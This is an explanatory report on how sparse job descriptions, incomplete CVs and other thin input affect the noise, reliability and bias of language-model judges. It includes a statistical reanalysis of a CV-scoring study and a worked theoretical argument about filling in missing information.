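# How the quality and quantity of input affect the reliability of language-model judgements

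## What a model's judgement is made from, and what counts as noise

People use language models to score job applicants, grade essays, rate documents and assess patients. Researchers call a model that scores, labels or ranks material in this way a judge. The input is often poor. For example, a recruiter may type one line of instructions and attach a CV that omits half of the applicant's career. Whether incomplete input makes a model's judgements less reliable depends on which part is incomplete and on what "reliable" means, since some researchers use the word for the consistency of a judge's own judgements and others for their agreement with people's.

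### From prompt to score

A language model is a program that extends text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the cycle in *The Token Not Taken*. The model takes in the prompt, which is all the text it receives, and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It converts those scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again.

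In sampling, the decoder picks each token at random, with a chance equal to the token's probability. The temperature setting adjusts these probabilities. The decoder divides every raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are in contention for a candidate's mark, 72 and 68, and the raw score of 72 is one unit higher. At temperature 1, the decoder picks 72 in about 73 of every 100 runs, and at temperature 0.5 in about 88. At temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

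Even at temperature 0, repeated runs can differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. Busy servers process many requests together, and the make-up of the batch changes that order, which slightly changes the sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one is chosen. Messing (2026) points out, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, that the single answer given at temperature 0 looks the same whether the model's probabilities strongly favoured it or barely did.

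### Criteria and evidence

The input to a judgement has two parts, criteria and evidence. The criteria state what to assess and how, and can include instructions, a job description, a rubric or a reference answer. The evidence describes the thing under assessment, and can be a CV, an essay or case notes.

Suppose a company is hiring a warehouse manager and has a CV from a candidate, Ana. If the instruction is only "score this applicant for a management job from 0 to 100", the criteria are underspecified, because several standards would satisfy them. One reader could give most weight to years in charge of staff, and another to formal qualifications. Now suppose the company specifies that the job requires a forklift licence and five years of running a night shift, but Ana's CV lists her employers without dates and never mentions licences. The criteria are now clear, but the evidence is incomplete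 because it lacks facts that they call for.

A vague instruction and missing evidence, such as the dates absent from Ana's CV, are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. They interact, however, because whether evidence is complete depends on the criteria. A CV without dates is complete for an employer who does not care about length of service, but it becomes incomplete if the employer adds a length-of-service requirement to the job description. Either problem can make judgements noisier, though in different ways.

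### Four ways a score can move while the candidate stays the same

Noise is variation in judgements that does not come from differences between the things judged. If Ana's score moves and Ana has not changed, the cause is one of these:

- another run of the same model on the same input, which produces retest noise;
- a prompt that states the same criteria in other words;
- a different model;
- a different document that carries the same facts, such as a CV with another layout or a wordier style.

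Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the first three. Two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the trials went against the model's own majority verdict. For the median question the figure was 4% to 6%, but for each model it exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. In a smaller test, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. The two models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so these figures apply to difficult judgements. The order of the answers was also shuffled between trials, so some of the 13.6% may be due to order rather than repetition alone.

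Evidence on restated documents is thinner. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested a simple version by padding answers with a stock passage that added nothing. They measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest model they tested and roughly 0.13 for a stronger family. Messing cites work by Romanou and colleagues in which rewriting inputs without changing their meaning accounted for nearly half of the variance in models' performance. Those models were taking tests, so the result is only weak evidence about models that assess documents.

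Distinguishing a reworded prompt from a changed one takes care. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, because it measures something else. Small omissions can matter as much. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice exam for models, differences in wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average result. Messing had excluded one further wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers broke off before giving one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The distinction is harder to draw when criteria are underspecified, because nobody has fixed the meaning a paraphrase should preserve.

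### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, and it has the convenient property that independent sources add up. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this to split the spread of a model's results in two. Write A for the result on case x in a run with random draw ε. Then

Var(A) = Varₓ( Eε[A] ) + Eₓ( Varε[A] )

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

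The data variance is the spread between cases after each case is averaged over many runs. The prediction variance is the spread between runs of the same case, averaged over all cases. Wang studies exams meant to measure a model's overall mark, which a lucky draw of easy questions can distort, so Wang counts both variances as noise. A recruiter wants to know how candidates differ, so for a recruiter the data variance is the signal and only the prediction variance is noise.

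This split has a blind spot. If one model under one wording always overrates long CVs, the excess repeats on every run and ends up in the data variance, counted as signal. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, pulls such effects out by varying the wording and the model on purpose. In its simplest form each score is a sum:

score = mean + item + prompt + (item × prompt) + replication

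The item is the case judged. The prompt term covers a wording that makes all scores harsher or milder, and the item × prompt term covers a wording that lifts some candidates past others. Replication is the rerun. Messing and Kishore both add terms for the model. For someone who wants to rank cases, the share of signal is then

item ÷ ( item + item×prompt/P + item×model/M + item×prompt×model/PM + replication/PMR )

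where P, M and R are the numbers of prompts, models and runs that go into the average. Kishore illustrates it with artificial data, 120 short texts by language learners. With one prompt, one model and one run the sum is 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108), or 0.74. Yet agreement across reruns of a single set-up in the same data is 0.93, because a rerun cannot expose the three middle terms. Five runs lift 0.74 only to 0.78, whereas one run from each of three models lifts it to 0.87. The formula shows why: R divides the last term and nothing else.

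Real data show the same pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Overall severity of the model | 16.7% |
| Models ranking essays differently | 14.3% |
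| Models treating topics differently | 1.0% |
| Reruns | 7.8% |

How reliable these scores are depends on the claim they are meant to support. The variance components give a reliability of about 0.91 for the claim that the same model would rank the essays the same way on another run. The figure falls to 0.72 for the claim that a different model would rank them the same way, and to 0.60 for the claim that a different model would give them the same marks. Variation between reruns is the smallest problem here, at 7.8%, and between 38% and 100% of it, depending on the model, came from the choice to run at temperature 0.7.

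Essay scoring may be a favourable case. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on a range of qualities, and only 34.4% of the variation came from differences between the texts. Users who score each case once cannot do any of these calculations because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes, they cannot compute the noise floor from a single run.

### Reliability, validity and bias in a small example

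Suppose two more people apply for the warehouse job, and a judge scores all three candidates three times with nothing changed between runs. The pass mark is 70.

| Candidate | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 78 | 74 | 82 | 78 | 4.0 |
| Ben | 69 | 68 | 73 | 70 | 2.6 |
| Cho | 61 | 59 | 66 | 62 | 3.6 |

The standard deviation measures retest noise in points. Ana's scores differ from her mean by 0, −4 and +4. The squares of these differences add up to 32. Dividing by two, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 16, so her standard deviation is 4 points. The three candidates' variances are 16, 7 and 13, which average 12, so typical retest noise is the square root of 12, about 3.5 points.

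The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes on a rerun, or after some other change that should not matter. Ana always passes, Cho always fails, and Ben fails twice and passes once, so one case in three flips. Ben's scores are the steadiest of the three, but his verdict flips because they are close to the pass mark. The flip rate therefore depends on how close the cases are to the pass mark as well as on how noisy the judge is. Yagubyan instead counts the share of runs that disagree with their case's majority verdict, which here would be one run in nine, or 11%.

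Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the things judged. The three means have a variance of 64. Each mean averages three runs, so noise contributes 12 ÷ 3 = 4 of that variance, and stable differences contribute the other 60. The reliability of a single score is therefore 60 ÷ (60 + 12), or 0.83, a ratio known as an intraclass correlation. For the average of three runs, reliability rises to 60 ÷ 64, or 0.94.

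Reliability is a ratio, so it depends on both the judge and the pool of candidates. If the same judge, with the same 3.5 points of noise, scores three near-equals whose stable variance is 4, reliability drops to 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found similar variation in a related coefficient, which measures consistency across checklist items. In simulations where the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72% of verdicts, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Readers therefore can't learn much about a judge from a reliability figure unless they also know the spread of the cases.

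Validity is how closely scores track the quality that the user wants to measure, and bias is a systematic error in one direction. Measuring either requires an outside standard, which the table doesn't include. Suppose an experienced panel interviews the candidates. The judge's reliability is 0.83 whatever ratings the panel gives, but its validity and bias depend on them. If the panel rates the candidates 68, 60 and 52, the judge has ranked them perfectly but with a bias of +10 points, and Ana passes when she should fail. If the panel rates them 62, 78 and 70, the judge's average matches the panel's, so its overall bias is zero, but its scores correlate with the panel's at −0.5.

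Biases of this sort are large in practice. The harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's twelve models differed by 219 points on the 1,000-point scale, even though all twelve had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. As Sunkavalli points out, averaging more runs makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, because the error is consistent across runs.

### What kappa and alpha add

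Many judges return labels instead of numbers, so the obvious measure of agreement between two runs, or between a judge and a person, is the percentage of cases where their labels match. When one label is common, this percentage can be high by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who choose between two labels and each pick the first label 95% of the time. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

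Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In the table above, runs 1 and 3 give the same pass or fail for two candidates out of three. Run 1 passes one candidate and run 3 passes two, so chance agreement is (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9. Kappa is (6/9 − 4/9) ÷ (5/9), or 0.40, a much less comfortable number than 67%. Yagubyan's two models, with their 76% agreement, had a kappa of 0.51.

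Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of runs and with missing scores, and it can count a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. For the nine scores in the table, it is 0.79. Haldar and Hockenmaier used it to measure how consistently each of three models judged, across three identical runs, whether a summary was faithful to its article. The values were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, all below the customary threshold of 0.8.

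### Consistent and uninformative

A judge that gives every candidate 70 has no retest noise, because its standard deviation across runs and its flip rate are both zero. It also has no reliability, because its scores don't differ between candidates. The formula gives 0 ÷ 0, and if the scores varied even slightly at random, the expected share of signal would be zero. Kappa also becomes 0 ÷ 0, because two runs that pass every candidate agree completely and would be expected to do so by chance. If the candidates' true merits average 70, the judge has zero overall bias too, yet its scores are no use for choosing between them.

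The example is artificial, but something similar could happen when input is scarce. A judge given almost no information might give the same middling mark each time. Retest noise would then shrink as information was removed, and a study that measured only the variation between reruns would record an improvement.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a milder version of the problem in two judge models, both open and small enough to run locally. GPT-2, an old and weak model, produced 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge model scored it three times using the same rubric, which described bands of scores. "Reliability" in Tiwari's title means agreement with people, which this report calls validity.

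| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation across runs (points) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human average (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Bias (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The judge that repeated itself more often was also further from the human scores on every measure. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, which is high for open-ended answers, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap. The two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, more closely than either did with the people, so agreement between models, like a judge's consistency with itself, would have been poor evidence of accuracy. Tiwari does not report the judges' temperature, and a low setting could account for much of the repetition.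 The study covers only small models marking mostly weak answers, so its correlations should not be assumed to hold for the best current systems.

Judges can also be consistent without being valid when they compare pairs of answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of spring 2026, on pairs shown in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, among the highest in the study. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one slot about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within half a percentage point of 50%. Better models can therefore avoid a particular bias, but rerunning these two on the same input would not have shown which one was biased.

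## An early test: scoring CVs against a shortened job description

In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) tested how scarce input affects CV scoring. They compared three language models with three professional recruiters, and in one condition cut the job description to a few essentials. They concluded that models give "meaningful signals with detailed prompts but noise under information scarcity". Their data support much less than that, because few of their numbers measure noise in the previous section's sense.

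### Three models, three recruiters and ten CVs at a time

The models were Claude, GPT and Gemini. The paper gives only these product names, with no versions or temperature settings. One recruiter had worked for more than eight years in multinational companies, another for six years with start-ups, and the third for ten years in both. All six evaluators scored applicants for a post as associate product manager in Gurgaon, India, from 0 to 100. They worked with four versions of the job information:

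- a full description, with responsibilities, location and pay;
- the full description plus a profile of an established multinational software company;
- the full description plus a profile of a small, fast-growing start-up;
- a shortened description, with only the job title, a basic account of the role and the core requirements.

One set of CVs consisted of ten copies of a single CV, and the other of ten different CVs drawn at random from a pool of 30. The evaluators scored the different CVs under all four versions, but the copies only under the first three.

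Each model had to act as a head of talent acquisition, score "the 10 resumes attached in this chat" and explain how it had divided the 100 marks. The prompt contained no rubric, so each model devised its own marking scheme. GPT gave work experience 30% of the marks under the full description and 25% when it also had the multinational's profile. Even the full description set out only what the job involved, not how much each qualification should count.

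### Higher marks from GPT, steadier ones from the recruiters

The table gives each model's average score. F measures how large the gaps between the three averages are relative to the spread of scores within each model, so a large F means the gaps are hard to explain by chance.

| CVs | Job information | Claude | GPT | Gemini | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one CV | Full description | 69.4 | 50.5 | 72.8 | 10.68 |
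| | Full, plus multinational | 66.5 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 2.59 |
| | Full, plus start-up | 73.3 | 77.8 | 73.6 | 0.70 |
| Ten different CVs | Full description | 66.6 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 0.11 |
| | Full, plus multinational | 67.5 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 4.66 |
| | Full, plus start-up | 61.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 3.83 |
| | Shortened description | 65.6 | 82.9 | 72.0 | 7.70 |

For the ten different CVs, the three models' average scores were almost the same under the full description but 17.3 points apart under the shortened one. Most of the change came from GPT's average, which rose from 64.3 to 82.9. Varshney and Ganuthula call this score inflation and suggest that GPT interprets missing information optimistically. Claude's average hardly changed, but its scores had a standard deviation of 15.1, which they take as a sign that it applied its criteria inconsistently.

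The recruiters averaged 43.0, 68.5 and 45.0 with the shortened description, close to their averages of 47.5, 65.8 and 41.3 across all conditions with these CVs. Varshney and Ganuthula conclude that professional experience protects people against scarce information, and that models lack this protection. They advise companies to standardise job descriptions and keep people involved in complex decisions.

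The comparison with recruiters also has problems. The third recruiter gave every candidate zero in some of the later conditions, perhaps from fatigue. Varshney and Ganuthula left those conditions out of the average of 41.3. But they report every test of models against recruiters with the degrees of freedom for six evaluators and ten scores each, so the zeros apparently stayed in the tests and exaggerated the differences. Under the full description, two recruiters' averages for the ten copies were 60.0 and 62.5, above GPT's 50.5, although they write that the recruiters' averages were below the models' in all conditions. With the shortened description, the recruiters' averages were 25.5 points apart, further than the models', so the recruiters would have been the noisier group if gaps between averages counted as noise.

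### Which of these numbers measure noise

The study has 420 scores, exactly one for each combination of its seven conditions, six evaluators and ten CVs. Varshney and Ganuthula's prompt has the model give all ten scores in one chat, and the paper includes one marking scheme per model and condition. Each model's ten scores in a condition therefore seem to come from a single conversation, although they don't give the number of conversations. If so, the study didn't retest any model.

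The F values reflect differences in severity between models rather than retest noise. Such differences are common in CV screening. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models reached different final verdicts on 39% of CVs, and GPT-5.1 gave higher average marks than the other two. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) asked four models to score CVs from 0 to 100 and to shortlist or reject them. The score cutoff that best reproduced a model's own shortlist was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A 17-point gap between two models' averages may therefore mean only that they use the scale differently.

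Claude's standard deviation of 15.1 describes variation within one model, but the ten CVs came from ten different people, so the figure combines real differences between applicants with any noise in the scores.

Only the ten copies of one CV come close to a measurement of noise, since any spread in their scores is unwarranted. The paper doesn't list the spread by condition, but it follows from the means and F. With ten scores per model,

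F = 10 × variance of the three means ÷ average variance within a model

For the shortened description the three means have a variance of 76.5. Ten times that, divided by 7.70, gives 99.4, and the square root is a typical spread of 10.0 points within a model. The same calculation for the other conditions gives these figures:

| Job information | Ten copies of one CV | Ten different CVs |
|---|---|---|
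| Full description | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Full, plus multinational | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Full, plus start-up | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Shortened description | no data | 10.0 |

The empty cell could have shown whether a shorter description makes scores noisier. In the column for different CVs, the scores were least spread out under the shortened description. That could mean less noise, or that the models distinguished less between candidates. Either way, it gives no sign that scores became more erratic.

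The table also shows that, even with the full job description, the models' scores varied almost as much across ten copies of one CV as across ten different people's CVs. Under that description, with or without a company profile, the average variance was about 117 for the copies and 132 for the different CVs. If the variance among the copies is pure noise, only 15 of the 132 reflects real differences, a reliability of about 0.11.

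That estimate is rough because it takes the noise from a single CV, but it is far worse than other studies of CV scoring would suggest. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that only 2.48% of Gemini 2.0's scores for candidate-job pairs changed between runs, and none by more than one point, in scores that ranged from 3 to 9.8. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) submitted each CV three times to each of 13 versions of commercial chatbots, using a new chat each time. Ten of the 13 had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75. Webster's CVs ranged from highly qualified to underqualified, which raises the correlation, but the gap from 0.11 is still large.

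One possible explanation is the shared chat. A model that has to list scores for ten attachments may assume they come from ten applicants and give them different scores. Each score also depends on the earlier ones, because the model reads them before writing the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They labelled a text as a revision and added a random earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of eight models then marked the text lower than they did without the label and score, by between 0.025 and 0.706 points on average. Warning the models to disregard this information did not reduce the effect on scores. The earlier score was presented as belonging to the same piece of work, so the result is only indirect evidence of how candidates' scores in one list affect each other.

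A CV's position also affects how models judge it. Roy and colleagues showed their four models pairs of CVs in both orders, and all four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs in a list, the models were most likely to pick the strongest when it was last. An effect like this could give identical copies different scores depending on their place in the list, and the differences would recur on every rerun in the same order. The scores of the ten different CVs could likewise reflect position as well as merit.

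### Two misprinted results and a missing condition

The p-value is the chance of an F at least this large if the models did not really differ. For three models with ten scores each, there is an exact formula:

p = (1 + 2F/27)^(−13.5)

Five of the seven printed p-values match their F statistics, allowing for rounding. The other two appear to have misplaced decimal points. For the ten copies under the full description, F = 10.68 gives 0.0004, where the paper has 0.004, but both values are small enough that the conclusion doesn't change. For the ten different CVs with the start-up profile, F = 3.83 gives 0.034, where the paper has 0.344. Varshney and Ganuthula concluded from the printed value that the models did not differ significantly, but the correct value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

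The correction weakens the case against the shortened description. The largest F, 10.68, came from a condition with a full description, although Varshney and Ganuthula describe the shortened description's F of 7.70 as the strongest evidence of inconsistency among the models in any condition. With the correction, the models also differed significantly in all three conditions that used ten different CVs and something other than the plain full description. Two of those conditions added information, so disagreement between models accompanied longer prompts as well as the shorter one.

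Other details suggest that the statistics need recalculating from the raw scores. In the abstract, Varshney and Ganuthula count eight comparisons between models, but the results contain seven. In the tests that include recruiters, the p-values 0.0015, 0.0007 and 0.0065 appear for the ten copies and again for the ten different CVs, although the F values differ. Those F values are all above 11, so the p-values should be below one in a million. The printed F and p values cannot both be right, though the error doesn't help the authors' argument, since the printed p-values are larger than the F values imply.

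Even a correct p-value assumes that the ten scores are independent, and ten scores from one conversation probably are not.

### Did the shorter description raise GPT's marks?

GPT's rise of 18.6 points is the most striking result, and a change of candidates can't explain it because it concerns the same ten CVs. GPT's average rose even more when Varshney and Ganuthula gave it the ten copies and added a company profile to the full description, by 25.6 points for the multinational and 27.3 for the start-up. It is hard to see why adding information would raise GPT's scores if a lack of information is what makes it score generously.

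With the multinational's profile, GPT's average score rose from 50.5 to 76.1 for the copies but fell from 64.3 to 58.5 for the different CVs. Varshney and Ganuthula report both changes as significant and present the fall as continued adaptation to context. The copied CV might have suited a multinational unusually well, but these opposite changes would also be expected if GPT's severity varied between conversations, for example because it invented a new marking scheme each time.

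If ten independent scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard error of 10 ÷ √10, or 3.2 points. If conversations also differ in severity, with a standard deviation of 10 points, all ten scores from one conversation share that error, and averaging them does not reduce it. The standard error of one conversation's average is then √(100 + 10), or 10.5 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 14.8 points, so a jump of 18.6 would not be unusual.

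The 10 points of variation between conversations are an assumption that the study has no data to test. Webster found that whole batches of scores can shift, even though every CV had its own chat. In 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, the scores changed significantly between the three rounds, and the largest change was a fall of 9.1 points. Webster's results also show why the missing version names matter. One version of Gemini scored the underqualified candidate nearly 30 points lower than another did, a bigger gap than any in Varshney and Ganuthula's table.

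There is better evidence that models become more generous when they lack a standard. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT and Claude models grade the same exam answers with and without parts of the scoring standard. The average mark rose by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale when the models had neither criteria nor an official answer, but by only 1.6 when they still had the official answer. This makes some inflation in GPT's CV scores plausible, though job applicants, unlike exam answers, can't be checked against an answer key. The effect also seems to depend on what is removed, and Varshney and Ganuthula's shortened description kept the core requirements.

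### What survives, and a design that would settle the rest

In one set of conversations, GPT marked ten CVs much higher against a shortened job description, while Claude's average stayed the same and Gemini's rose by 6.6 points. An employer with a fixed pass mark therefore has reason to check the average again whenever the job description changes. The study doesn't show that any model became noisier, because nobody repeated a judgement under the shortened description. It also didn't test incomplete evidence, since Varshney and Ganuthula shortened only the criteria and gave the models the same CVs throughout.

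The quickest check would be to score one CV ten times under each description, with a new chat for every score. This would be a weak test, because with ten runs each, the standard deviation under one description would have to be about twice that under the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

A stronger design would test every combination of factors. Three named models could score all 30 CVs in the original pool under both descriptions, using six wordings of the prompt and three runs of each, for a total of 3,240 scores. Every score would again come from a new chat. Each model would have 180 sets of three reruns per description, so a gap of about 11% between the two standard deviations would be enough to tell them apart. The wordings should differ only in things that don't affect the standard, such as the role the model plays or the output format. Kishore recommends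 using six to ten wordings, checked by two experts, because estimates from three or four are very imprecise. Messing suggests running a small pilot with many models first, since the choice of judge usually matters more than further reruns.

Sunkavalli found that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed essay judges' average severity by no more than 9 points in 1,000, but removed much of the variation between reruns. If CV scoring behaves the same way, a test at both settings would show a much larger change in measured noise than in measured inflation.

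The analysis would then split the variance separately for each description, and the possible effects of a shorter one would no longer be confused:

| Change under the shortened description | Meaning |
|---|---|
| More variation between reruns | More retest noise |
| Models rank the candidates more differently | The choice of model matters more |
| Higher average, same ranking | Inflation, which matters for a fixed pass mark |
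| Smaller stable differences between candidates | Lower reliability, even if noise stays the same |

Two additions would address questions the original test left open. Scoring some of the CVs ten to a chat, in rotated order, would show how much of the spread in scores among identical copies came from the shared conversation. Removing dates, duties or qualifications from the CVs while keeping the full job description, with the same models and applicants, would test the effect of incomplete evidence.

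## Why missing information should make judgements noisier

Varshney and Ganuthula's experiment could not show whether a shorter job description makes scores noisier. But there is a theoretical reason to expect missing information to make scores noisier, whether it is missing from the criteria or from the evidence.

### The argument in four premises

1. To return a score, a judge must fill in any standard or fact that the input leaves open.
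2. More than one filling fits the input.
3. The score depends on which filling the judge uses.
4. The filling varies between runs, wordings or models.

If all four hold, scores vary while the thing judged stays the same, which is noise by definition.

Suppose Ana's CV doesn't mention a forklift licence that the job requires. In one run, the model may infer from her warehouse experience that she almost certainly has one. In the next, it may mark her down because it can't confirm that she does. Both readings fit the CV. Underspecified criteria have the same effect. If the instruction doesn't specify the relative importance of experience and qualifications, the model has to choose a weighting, and its choice may vary between runs.

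In multiple imputation, statisticians fill each gap in a dataset several times with plausible values drawn at random, analyse every completed version, and use the spread between the results to measure how much the gaps matter. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) likens repeated answers from a language model to this procedure. Each answer implicitly fills in the missing information, although the model never has to write it down. On this view, answers ought to vary more when more information is missing, because answers that stay the same regardless don't reflect the added uncertainty.

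### From the premises to the conclusion

Let S be Ana's score and Z the filling, which here is either "licence" or "no licence". For a fixed CV and job description, the law of total variance gives

Var(S) = E[ Var(S | Z) ] + Var( E[S | Z] )

noise = average variance within a filling + variance between fillings

Wang used the same law to split the spread of scores over many cases. Here it splits the noise on a single case.

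Suppose the model assumes Ana has a licence in 70% of runs and gives her an average score of 78 in those runs. In the other 30%, it assumes she has none and gives her an average of 58. Under either assumption, the scores have a variance of 12, the typical retest noise in the earlier example. The difference between the two averages adds a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 20², or 84. The total variance is 96, which gives a standard deviation of 9.8 points. If the CV had made clear whether Ana has a licence, the standard deviation would be 3.5 points.

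The variance between fillings is zero only if the judge always uses the same filling or every filling leads to the same average score. The premises exclude both, so this variance is positive and the incomplete input produces more noise than the completed inputs do on average.

Adding information makes judgements less noisy only on average, and a particular fact can make a judgement noisier. If Ana's CV said that her licence was suspended pending an appeal, the model might be less consistent than if the CV didn't mention a licence. The derivation also assumes that a model scores a candidate the same way whether it reads that she has a licence or only supposes that she does.

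The type of noise depends on what causes assumptions about the missing information to vary. If two models each make a fixed but different assumption about unlisted licences, they will judge Ana differently, but rerunning either model will not reveal the problem.

### Objections to each premise

A judge could ask for the missing fact or decline to score instead of filling the gap. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. This is the company's description of its own product, and in many screening systems nobody is there to answer, since the software is built to receive a number. An employer could instead set a rule, such as treating an unlisted licence as absent. The rule still fills the gap, so the premise still holds, but it fills the gap the same way every time and adds no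 noise. It does produce an error whenever a candidate has a licence but forgot to list it.

A gap in the input has only one plausible filling when the model can infer the missing information from the rest of the input or recall it from training. Van Buuren asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 400 questions about short passages, ten times each with the passage and ten times without it, at temperature 0.7. For 13.5% of the questions, the model answered correctly every time in both conditions. Without the passage, for example, it could still say which team had represented its conference at Super Bowl 50. Similarly, a missing job title in a recruiter's file can be obvious from the list of duties. However, an applicant's personal history is rarely in a model's training data, so the model will recall fewer missing details for CVs than for trivia.

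Many gaps also make no difference to the result. If a job requires both a licence and five years of night shifts, and Ana's CV shows that she has never worked nights, she fails whether or not she has a licence. Her case is determinable, meaning that no possible value of the missing facts would change the conclusion. Gaps in the criteria can be harmless too. Suppose Ana deserves 80 for experience and 60 for qualifications, and the weight on experience varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Her score then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × (80 − 60), or 4 points. A candidate who deserves 70 for both gets 70 under any weighting. An unclear weighting therefore adds noise mainly for candidates with uneven strengths.

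The fourth premise, that fillings vary, is the most doubtful, because a judge may have a default that it applies every time. In van Buuren's test, the model gave the same wrong answer on every run without the passage for 10.2% of the questions, all of which it had answered correctly with the passage. For example, it kept answering that "AFC" stood for "Asian Football Confederation", although the passage was about American football. Answers varied for 43.8% of the questions, and another 32.5% fitted neither pattern. The premise therefore held more often than it failed, at least for short factual questions and one small model. It is less certain to hold for a score out of 100, because a judge that is unsure can give a middling score every time, and a short factual question has no equivalent answer.

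How missing information gets filled in may also depend much more on the model than on the wording. Messing analysed 141 safety ratings in which three models judged whether other models' answers were acceptable. About 94% of answers were clearly safe. The disagreement came from borderline cases, where the judges differed over whether a refusal was adequate, a standard that criteria often leave open. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and judges' differences over particular items for another 16.7%. Wording by itself accounted for under 0.5%, though judges' different reactions to the wordings added 12.4%. Reruns also contributed under 0.5%, partly because averaging many ratings cancelled out most of their noise. A user who tested one model with several wordings could have wrongly concluded that the standard was clear.

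### Guessing and giving a best estimate

A simple model shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose candidates' merit has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The judge sees only items of evidence, such as a past job or a test result, each equal to the candidate's merit plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 20. The judge knows the mean and both standard deviations.

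With n items, the best estimate of a candidate's merit is a compromise between the average of the items and the average of the pool:

best estimate = 60 + w × (average of the items − 60), where w = n ÷ (n + 4)

The 4 is the variance of an item's error divided by the variance of merit, 400 ÷ 100. The weight w is 0.2 for one item, 0.5 for four items and 0.8 for sixteen. The evidence leaves a range of plausible values for merit, called the posterior distribution, which is centred on the best estimate and has a variance of 100 × (1 − w).

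Two judges could see the same evidence and reason equally well, yet choose their scores differently. One might report a random draw from the posterior, while the other always reports the posterior mean, which is the best estimate.

| | 1 item | 4 items | 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge that samples a guess** | | | |
| Retest standard deviation (points) | 8.9 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
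| Correlation with merit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Typical distance from merit (points) | 12.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| **Judge that reports the mean** | | | |
| Retest standard deviation (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation between candidates (points) | 4.5 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Correlation with merit | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Typical distance from merit (points) | 8.9 | 7.1 | 4.5 |

The sampling judge behaves as expected from the four-premise argument. Its scores always have a total variance of 100. With one item, 20 of that reflects stable differences between candidates and the other 80 is retest noise. With sixteen items, stable differences account for 80 and retest noise for 20.

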